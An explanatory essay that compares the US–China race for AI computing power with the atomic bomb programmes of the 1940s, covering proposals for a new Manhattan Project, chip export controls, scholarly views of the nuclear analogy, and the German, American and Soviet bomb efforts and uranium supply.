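# Computing power in the US–China AI competition, and the comparison with the atomic bomb programmes of the 1940s

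## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Since late 2024, American officials have cited it as a model for developing artificial intelligence (AI), with China in the place of the wartime enemy. The most explicit proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

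The commissioners, who approved the report unanimously, described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, since a system could equal an ordinary person in every domain and still be worse than the best mathematician at mathematics. The specific measures are more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The commissioners asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of others. Anna Tong's Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reported that the commissioners stressed partnership with private firms but gave no specific investment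 strategy.

Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, took up the comparison in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium. He was at an event, co-hosted by OpenAI, where more than 1,000 government scientists spent the day trying out AI models. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). The radio station WPLN quoted him as adding that it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". In April he called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" in the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), when explaining why the department was offering federal land to data centre builders.

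President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It establishes a programme of AI for science. Subject to funding from Congress, the Energy Department is to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal datasets and apply them to at least 20 research problems in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. The order opens with a "race for global technology dominance" but does not mention China or AGI. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared the programme's scale to that of the Apollo programme, which did not produce a weapon. The Manhattan Project comparison is therefore now applied both to a proposed race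 to AGI and to a research programme that could succeed without AGI.

People who want to restrain AI draw on nuclear history too. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observed that nuclear weapons appear to have become the dominant analogy for AI, and that would-be regulators look to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The nuclear comparison in general therefore favours no particular policy, although the Manhattan Project version favours speed.

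### Chips and uranium

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Training searches for good values for these weights. A computer passes examples through the model, measures how far the output misses the target, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Running the model means passing a user's request through the finished weights to get an answer. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip, such as the American firm Nvidia's H100 or the Chinese firm Huawei's Ascend, does a great many of these operations at once.

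Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it either as a stock of chips or as the number of arithmetic operations performed. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total rated arithmetic speed. A thousand chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as 500 H100-equivalents. The unit is rather crude, since two stocks with the same count may still differ in memory, in the links between chips and in software. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

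Atomic bombs work by nuclear fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out, but above a certain mass it grows. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, describes the simplest uranium bomb as one that joins two masses, each too small to sustain the reaction, into one that is large enough. Plutonium, a metal that reactors make from uranium, can also sustain the reaction, but its properties rule out this simple design.

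Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which will not sustain an explosion. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but it is slow and expensive because the two kinds of atom are chemically almost identical. The fissile material in a bomb is either uranium rich in uranium-235 or plutonium. Each further bomb needs more of this material, whereas a trained AI model is a file that contains no chips and can be copied by anyone who holds it.

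### Three different contests

The phrase "Manhattan Project" can bring to mind at least three periods. From 1942 to 1945, the United States worked on the bomb because it feared Germany would get it first. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, it was the only country with the weapon. The long build-up of American and Soviet arsenals followed.

A technology race is a contest to reach a technical result first, whether or not the result is a weapon. An arms race is a contest in which states build up military power in response to one another. The wartime project fits the idea of a technology race, at least as its scientists understood their situation; Martin and Halina point out that the German effort was nowhere near a working weapon and that nobody on the Allied side knew this. The years after 1949 were an arms race. The years of American monopoly before that fit neither term well.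 The United States already had the bomb, the Soviet Union was trying to build one, and policymakers in Washington had to decide what to do with their lead. Some influential people considered giving it up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the proposals of those years, including the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work.

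Officials mix these periods without saying so. At Oak Ridge, Wright spoke of a new Manhattan Project, and in the same press release Representative Chuck Fleischmann promised to "win the AI Arms Race". The Manhattan Project was a crash programme from the war against Germany, while the arms race with a rival superpower belongs to the decades after 1949. The hope of keeping the decisive material from a rival took shape during the war and mattered most during the US nuclear monopoly.

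The lesson drawn from the comparison depends on which period a speaker has in mind. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("Artificial intelligence is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), a Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) dates the danger to human existence from the hydrogen bomb of the 1950s. On that view, the 1940s are the wrong precedent for existential risk. The arms race also offers a warning about fear of a rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was wrong. A Foreign Policy article, relayed in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, likens it to present American thinking about Chinese AI.

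### Four claims and the policies they support

The comparison combines four claims: that a rival is close behind, that the first to finish wins decisively, that one scarce material determines the pace, and that a state project is the way to build the technology. Any of them could be true even if the others are false, and each has its own political use.

Wright argued that delay is dangerous when a rival is close behind, and used this to support building data centres on federal land, with faster permits for new power plants and a target of starting operation by the end of 2027. The same argument works equally well against anyone who proposes a pause. The Foreign Policy article gives the premise some support, putting the best Chinese models only months behind the American ones, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. But the same article holds that Beijing cares more about spreading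 AI through its economy than about having the best model. If so, China is pursuing a different goal and is not close behind in the sense the argument requires.

A close rival is grounds for an emergency only if finishing second would do serious harm, as it would if the first to finish wins decisively. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters in 2024 that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Martin and Halina quote a stronger version from Vladimir Putin, who said the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world". The extreme case is known in the strategic literature as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. People who expect such a lead have reason to put AI ahead of other public spending and to accept risks in order to be early. They also have reason to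 sabotage a rival who might get there first. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from trying on its own to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds.

The claim about a scarce material underlies export controls, the rules that require a government licence before listed goods may go to certain countries or buyers. The Commission's 2024 report already proposed a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies. The commissioners issued 30 new recommendations in November 2026, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) put AI, chips and data security in its headline. The commissioners judged that China still had far less computing power available and that American restrictions were the main reason, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for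 Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report. For this policy to work as its supporters hope, compute has to be the binding constraint, the input that limits output at present, and the United States and its allies have to be able to withhold it.

This claim is in some tension with the one about a close rival. If Washington can withhold the material that decides the pace, China should fall behind, and the case for emergency haste weakens. If China stays close without it, the material may not be decisive. An official can reconcile the two views, for instance by arguing that controls take years to have an effect, but speeches about a new Manhattan Project tend to leave out that step.

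The last claim, that a state project is the way to get there, justifies public contracts, priority ratings and federal land, and in stronger versions secrecy and central direction. The Manhattan Project was certainly a state project, with 130,000 workers at its peak and $2.2 billion spent by the end of the war, according to Energy Department figures cited in Rigzone's *USA Energy Sec Says We're at the Start of a New Manhattan*. Tooze objects that it was state industrial policy, whereas companies are building AI. The Chinese version of his column, Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), traces AI to the business of search engines and advertising. Private firms also did much of the wartime work, but the government set the goal and paid for it.

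In 2019, Martin and Halina raised a more awkward problem for the idea of a state project. The Manhattan Project could turn money into bombs because physicists had already worked out the principles of fission. What remained was hard engineering, and a test explosion would show whether it had worked. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. Martin and Halina also argued that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's cost, which is no longer true. AI's progress since 2019 also suggests that engineers can get a long way without a theory of intelligence. But the difficulty of defining the goal remains, and the Commission's two finishing lines are an example of it.

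### What scholars accept and reject

Hatz's review is the best guide to how researchers use nuclear history. She selected works that draw on a nuclear case or theory to derive lessons for AI governance, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging with such a case. Her 43 works therefore come mostly from people who already thought nuclear history worth drawing on, and their number is weak evidence of how scholars in general regard the analogy.

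Members of that group widely agree that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do global harm. Scholars also borrow the vocabulary of deterrence and stability. Hatz argues that this vocabulary can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it lets scholars state the difference precisely.

Scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, though they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI is possible. Many prefer "technology race". Such a race can still be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz summarises, found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature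 systems sooner.

Researchers also reject most proposals for copying nuclear institutions directly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies dominate the field, and no event has produced a shared view of the danger as Hiroshima did. The idea of controlling a physical input carries over best. Sastry and colleagues, again in Hatz's account, argue that chips, unlike data and algorithms, offer a way to control AI because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They grant that the comparison with uranium has limits, because chips emit no radiation for an inspector to detect and because releasing a model's weights could undo hardware controls in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

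This literature contains much less about the government crash programme that the Commission asked for. Hatz mentions it in her introduction, citing a Reuters news report, but it is not one of the four problem areas into which she sorts the research: the early handling of a new technology, strategy between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The scholars in her review who discuss the 1940s mainly ask how governments and scientists tried to control the bomb, and why they failed.

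## Was there a race to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s?

From 1939, scientists in the United States and Britain believed they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial bomb project, at about the time the Americans began theirs. The Soviet Union made a serious effort to build a bomb, but mostly after the United States had used atomic bombs in August 1945.

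### The fear of a German bomb

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published their results in January 1939. Physicists everywhere soon saw that fission might make a bomb possible. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, traces both the American and Soviet programmes to the fear that Germany would build one. Many of those who raised the alarm were refugees from Nazi rule. In the United States, the Hungarian-born physicists Leo Szilárd and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and urged Roosevelt to secure uranium ore and speed up research. He appointed an advisory committee, but little money followed. In February 1940, the Navy granted $6,000.

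The British took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously sooner than the Americans did. A bomb that needed many tons of uranium-235 would be useless, but in March 1940 a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated that between 1 and 100 kilograms would be enough, which a bomber could carry. The government formed the MAUD committee to examine the matter, and its members unanimously recommended building a bomb. They sent their report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of Roosevelt's advisory committee, locked it in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian member of MAUD, discovered this when he flew over in August 1941, and he took the case directly to leading American physicists. On 9 October 1941, after hearing of the British conclusions, Roosevelt approved a faster programme.

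The United States decided to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant asked for $90 million for the coming year, citing the danger of a German bomb. Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June. Five days later Arthur Compton, who led the reactor research in Chicago, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence on German work. He assumed that the German physicists were as capable as his own and that their government would act on the same knowledge in the same way. The warning also suited him, since he wanted the American work to go faster.

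The $90 million was far too little. Colonel James Marshall, the first head of the Army's part of the project, later said he had known nothing about fission but had known that nobody could build four plants for that money. A single explosives plant in Pennsylvania had just cost $128 million. The project employed 130,000 workers and ultimately cost about $2 billion, or roughly $28 billion in 2025 prices. More than 80% of the money went on plants to produce fissile material. In the peak year, spending reached about 0.4% of American GDP, according to Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for Congress.

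### What the Germans were doing

German scientists started early. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant wrote to the army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The army took over uranium research that September and called up the country's leading nuclear physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. By December 1939 Heisenberg had worked out the theory of a reactor in a secret report. He added that enriching uranium was the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any in existence. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker discussed a second possibility, using a new element made inside a reactor, which resembles the later plutonium route. The Germans therefore had some idea of both ways to make a bomb before the Americans had a serious programme.

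The Germans were slightly ahead in the laboratory for a time. Slides from a 2024 talk at the University of Michigan describe the German project as "ahead" until early 1942. In June of that year, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built the first German assembly that produced more neutrons than they fed into it, in Leipzig. Enrico Fermi, whose team in Chicago built the first working reactor, did a similar experiment a few weeks later, according to *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945* (Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues, 2025).

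But the German project was small. Kant puts it at little more than 70 to 100 scientists, scattered over universities and research institutes in groups that competed with one another. Several of its leaders also used it to keep young scientists away from the front. Kant thinks this loose arrangement may have been good for science but was too inefficient for solving a technical problem. He writes that only Harteck seemed to realise that building a bomb would require an industry.

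Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, explains why the Germans never built that industry. While Germany was winning quickly, it did not need a powerful new weapon, and uranium research had low priority. When the war slowed down in the winter of 1941–42, officials reviewed the work and concluded that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the outcome. The army withdrew, and a civilian research council continued the work at much the same modest scale. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, estimated in 1942 that a bomb would take three or four years, and Germany was short of the labour and materials for it. The Nuclear Museum adds that Hitler was much more interested in the V-2, a long-range missile. Walker also reports that the Germans kept some research going because the Americans, who had far greater resources, were apparently working on the bomb,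 so fear of a rival influenced Germany too, but it sustained only a research project.

The remaining German work was mainly an attempt to build a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Fermi used graphite, a form of carbon, but the Germans settled on heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Kant gives three reasons: Harteck had too little uranium to get a result with frozen carbon dioxide, Walther Bothe had misinterpreted his measurements of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and Heisenberg had calculated that a carbon reactor would need much more material. The project therefore depended on a single heavy-water plant in Norway, which the Allies attacked.

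The last German reactor experiment took place in April 1945 in a former beer cellar at Haigerloch, in the south-west of the country. Heisenberg's group hung 664 cubes of uranium in a tank of heavy water. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the generation before. A chain reaction sustains itself at *k* = 1. Below 1 it dies away, and each neutron from an outside source produces, in the simplest case, a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), neutrons, including itself. The group measured a multiplication of 6.7, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.85, short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction.

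Wiesenmüller and colleagues rebuilt the reactor in a computer simulation and obtained a *k* of 0.952, closer to success but still short of it. The simulation suggests that the group lacked heavy water rather than uranium. In a vessel 35% wider, the available uranium would have been enough, but the group would have needed almost two and a half times as much heavy water as it had. Heisenberg claimed after the war that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough.

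Even with a working reactor, the Germans would have been far from a bomb, because they had neither the large reactors nor the chemical plant needed to produce plutonium in quantity. After Fermi's reactor reached *k* = 1 in December 1942, the Americans still needed two and a half years and most of their $2 billion to reach a test. Belief in a close finish has nevertheless persisted. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an otherwise careful account of intelligence failure, says in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, a claim that the physics of Haigerloch rules out. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, writes that the Germans "came nowhere close".

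Historians still argue over whether the German scientists wanted to succeed. The Allies interned ten of them at Farm Hall, an English manor house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how the ten believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima, and then produced a self-serving story that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. Walker calls the claim a legend. A few scholars defend a version of it, in which the scientists, and even the army's weapons office, held back progress to avoid attracting political interest. The dispute matters more for judging Heisenberg than for deciding whether there was a race, because either way Germany had no crash programme for the Americans to beat.

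### Why the Americans carried on

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. British agents could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily, and they saw no sign of industrial-scale construction. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat this conclusion as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough raw material. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he spoke of the race to some of them in the past tense.

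Firmer evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies into Europe, where they seized documents, inspected laboratories and questioned scientists. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* relates that by November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Groves seems not to have fully agreed until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German materials and scientists.

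This news led one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Rotblat, a Polish physicist in its British contingent, had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then an American ally. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he wrote, "the whole purpose" of his being there had gone, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story that Rotblat left on principle is more complicated than it looks. Rotblat's article appeared four decades after the event, and he did not claim to remember Groves's exact words.

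Rotblat also explained why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought that most of the staff were content to let others decide how to use their work.

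The bomb's purpose had meanwhile changed. It was at first meant to deter Germany from using one of its own, whereas Japan, as scientists at Los Alamos knew, lacked the resources to make atomic bombs. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July some 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd, who had helped to start the effort. They recalled its defensive origin and asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender. The project tested its first device on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

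### The Soviet pursuit

The Soviet Union had a small wartime project. Stalin's government revived uranium research in the winter of 1942–43, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, partly because of intelligence about work abroad. The German army was deep inside the country, so the government could spare little for the research. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put the work under a special committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, the former chief of his secret police, and gave it priority for labour and materials.

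Kurchatov already had a good deal of information from the American programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In this design, which the Americans tested that July and then dropped on Nagasaki, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction takes off. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, separately passed on information about the design. The first Soviet device exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 with a force of about 22 kilotons of TNT. Lobner notes in a short account of the test that the device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb.

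Burr (2009) cites an estimate from David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* that intelligence saved the Soviets a year or two. On that estimate, they would have had a bomb by about 1951 without any spies. Other writers make the much stronger claim that only espionage on an enormous scale let the Soviet Union catch up within four years of the war.

Much of the disagreement is about what held the Soviets back. A proven blueprint could have saved them several years if the obstacle was the design, but less if it was the plutonium, because Kurchatov would still have had to find uranium, build reactors and wait for them to produce plutonium. The effect of espionage is also hard to separate from that of other kinds of help. Steury lists captured and recruited German scientists, information that the Americans published after the war, and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could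 work. No government knew this last fact before 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it to everyone.

American analysts expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. The forecasts that Steury traces became more precise over time and less accurate.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
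| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The CIA's July 1948 forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, went to President Truman. In it, the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible" and that "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953". The Soviets tested a bomb nearly four years before that date. In a cover note to the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official explained that the analysts had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners used the figures and preferred to be safe. Even so, the analysts' date of mid-1950 was most of a year too late.

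Steury argues that the analysts were so far off because they based their timetable on the American project and trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity helps to separate uranium metal from its ore, and analysts could think of no non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments implied that the Soviets might be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts believed the surveys, and judged that poor ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviets had gained from spies or German scientists.

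The Air Force detected the test through luck and good preparation. On 3 September 1949, one of its weather aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska with special filters, picked up radioactive debris. This was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events had caused the other 111. Burr recounts that on 20 September, while the debris was already being studied, a CIA office that was out of touch with this work issued a paper repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. Hillenkoetter then told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". That is more or less true counting from mid-1950, but his agency had called mid-1953 the most probable date.

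According to Burr, Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to accelerate its own programme. The American discovery of the test did help to prompt NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 in which American officials called for massive military spending. From then on, each side was clearly responding to the other.

### Could anyone have known in 1942?

From 1942 to 1945, the Americans were racing Germany, which had already dropped out. The real pursuit began after 1945, when the American success proved that a bomb could be built and led the Soviet Union to turn its small project into a crash programme. The publisher's description of Walker's book gives the same account, in which credible reports from Germany spurred the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Japan, which in turn spurred the Soviet effort.

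A quite strong defence of the American decision to start is that nobody in Washington could have known in 1942 that Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme. Germans had discovered fission, Heisenberg was still in Germany, and the German army had taken charge of the research. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Allied scientists had good reason to think Germany might be ahead. Even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with such a weapon could justify spending a great deal of money. The Germans had also made their decision in secret, based on a judgement of cost and time that turned out to be wrong about what the Americans could do.

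The reply is weaker as a defence of what came later. Compton had asked for better intelligence on Germany in June 1942, but Groves did not appoint a group to gather it until late 1943, more than a year after the decision to build. By then British intelligence had reached roughly the right conclusion about Germany. Groves demanded proof that no German project existed. Failing to find a project could never prove that, so by his standard the race could hardly end before Germany's defeat. The reply also doesn't explain why the work continued after the spring of 1945, when even Groves accepted that Germany had no bomb. The reasons by then were Japan, the Soviet Union and the momentum of a project close to success.

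Without its mistaken fear of Germany, the United States would probably not have spent so heavily on an unproven weapon in the middle of a war, and the bomb would have arrived later. Some writers suggest a delay of perhaps a decade, but this is a guess, since nobody can know how the Soviet Union or Britain would have acted in the meantime.

Governments do not always exaggerate their rivals, however. The Americans overestimated Germany in 1942 and underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949, both times by reasoning from their own experience. Compton assumed that the Germans would do what the Americans were about to do, and the CIA's analysts assumed that the Soviets would need at least as long as the Americans had taken, and longer because their ore was poor. The best evidence against these estimates came from particular observations, such as Heisenberg's unhurried movements and the trainloads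 of calcium from Bitterfeld, but the people in charge disregarded both.

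## How far did uranium and factories limit the bomb programmes?

The American analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 believed that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium. This was true in 1945, when the United States and Britain had already bought most of the uranium being mined. But ore supply did not limit the speed of the American project, because ore reached the United States faster than the refineries could process it. The slow and costly part was turning the uranium into material for a bomb.

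### Sengier's ore

Before the war, uranium was used mainly to colour pottery and glass, and companies mined its ore for radium. The richest ore came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo owned by the Belgian company Union Minière. It was about 65% uranium oxide, while the ore from most mines contained a small fraction of 1%. The company had so few buyers that it stopped mining in 1937, with thirty years' supply in stock.

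In May 1939 Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, warned the company's director, Edgar Sengier, that this material could bring catastrophe if an enemy obtained it. Sengier moved to New York that autumn. He failed to get about 3,200 tonnes of uranium compounds out of Belgium before the Germans invaded in May 1940. Fearing that they would also take the Congo, he then shipped 1,139 tonnes of the rich ore to New York, where it sat in a warehouse on Staten Island.

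American officials left Sengier's ore on Staten Island for almost two years. According to Smyth's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, had approached Union Minière in mid-1940. But when Sengier met officials in March 1942 to discuss metals, they wanted only his cobalt. In July the committee in charge of the bomb project saw no immediate need for more than the 54 tonnes it had ordered from a Canadian company with a mine near the Arctic Circle. A month later the committee learned that a dealer wanted to send 450 tonnes of Sengier's ore to the same company for refining. It realised that the company might fill its order with that ore instead of ore from the Canadian mine.

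Vannevar Bush asked the Army on 11 September to impose export controls on uranium. A week later Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols visited Sengier's office and left with an eight-sentence agreement written on a legal pad. The United States bought the ore on Staten Island and got first claim on another 2,700 tonnes in the Congo. The two sides soon agreed on a price of $1.60 a pound, including 60 cents for refining.

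Nichols later wrote that without Sengier's stock the project would not have had enough uranium to justify building its big plants. That is plausible for 1942, when the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo was flooded and boats could reach the Canadian mine only between July and early October. Sengier estimated in 1943 that reopening Shinkolobwe would take 18 to 20 months. Congolese ore mattered less over a longer period. By the end of 1946 the project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, against an original target of 1,500. About 68% of it was Congolese. The other 2,900 tonnes or so, mostly from Colorado and Canada, was almost twice the original target, though perhaps it did not arrive soon enough for the bombs of 1945.

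### Two routes to a bomb

Refiners dissolved the ore in nitric acid and converted it into pure uranium oxide. Turning the oxide into metal was harder until chemists in Iowa developed a better process in 1943. By the end of 1946 the Army had spent about $28 million on raw materials, little more than 1% of the project's roughly $2 billion, and $59 million on refining. Over 90% of the money went on producing fissile material, most of it on the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington.

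To enrich uranium, engineers at Oak Ridge had to exploit the difference in weight between uranium-235 and uranium-238, which is little more than 1%. In one plant they sent electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more tightly, and caught the two streams in separate pockets. In another they pumped uranium hexafluoride, a gas, through barriers full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352. The lighter molecules move √(352/349), or 1.0043, times as fast, so they pass through the holes slightly more often.

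Each pass through a diffusion barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.0043. That ratio is about 0.0073 to 1 in natural uranium and 4 to 1 in uranium enriched to 80%, roughly 550 times higher. A plant using only diffusion would therefore need at least about 1,470 stages, and more with imperfect barriers. In 1945 the engineers used diffusion for part of the enrichment and magnets for the final part.

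Simple bookkeeping gives the amount of natural uranium an enrichment plant needs. All the uranium that enters must leave as either product or waste, and the same is true of the uranium-235. If xf, xp and xw are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of product is:

(xp − xw) / (xf − xw)

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 80% uranium-235 takes about 190 kilograms of natural uranium (0.797 divided by 0.0042), if the natural uranium contains 0.72% uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3%. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to an average of roughly 80%, so it would have needed about 12 tonnes of natural uranium.

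The 0.3% is a modern assumption, under which the plant recovers almost 60% of the uranium-235. The wartime plants recovered far less. If their waste contained 0.6% uranium-235, they would have needed about 660 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of product, or 42 tonnes for the bomb. Some sources give a lower figure of 8.3 tonnes. That much natural uranium contains 60 kilograms of uranium-235, so it would be enough only if the plants lost none of it.

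Hanford made plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it turns into plutonium within days. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from the uranium without the many stages that enrichment requires. But so little of the uranium turns into plutonium that the Hanford reactors had to irradiate about 24 tonnes of it to produce the about 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. A reactor also needs a full load of uranium to sustain a chain reaction, which for the first Soviet production reactor was 150 tonnes.

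Sengier's drums on Staten Island contained roughly 600 tonnes of uranium, if the ore averaged 65% oxide. That was many times what went into the bombs of 1945, even allowing for the uranium that the plants wasted. From the end of 1942, Congolese ore arrived at about 400 tonnes a month, and the Army had to store the surplus. The Americans needed the ore to begin, but after that their progress depended on the factories.

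### The raids on Norwegian heavy water

The Allies could hardly deny Germany uranium once Germany had captured the Belgian stock. Heavy water, which the German physicists had chosen to slow the neutrons in their reactor, was a better target. In ordinary water, only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is the heavy kind, and concentrating these atoms took enormous amounts of electricity. The only plant making heavy water in quantity was at Vemork in southern Norway, next to a large hydroelectric station.

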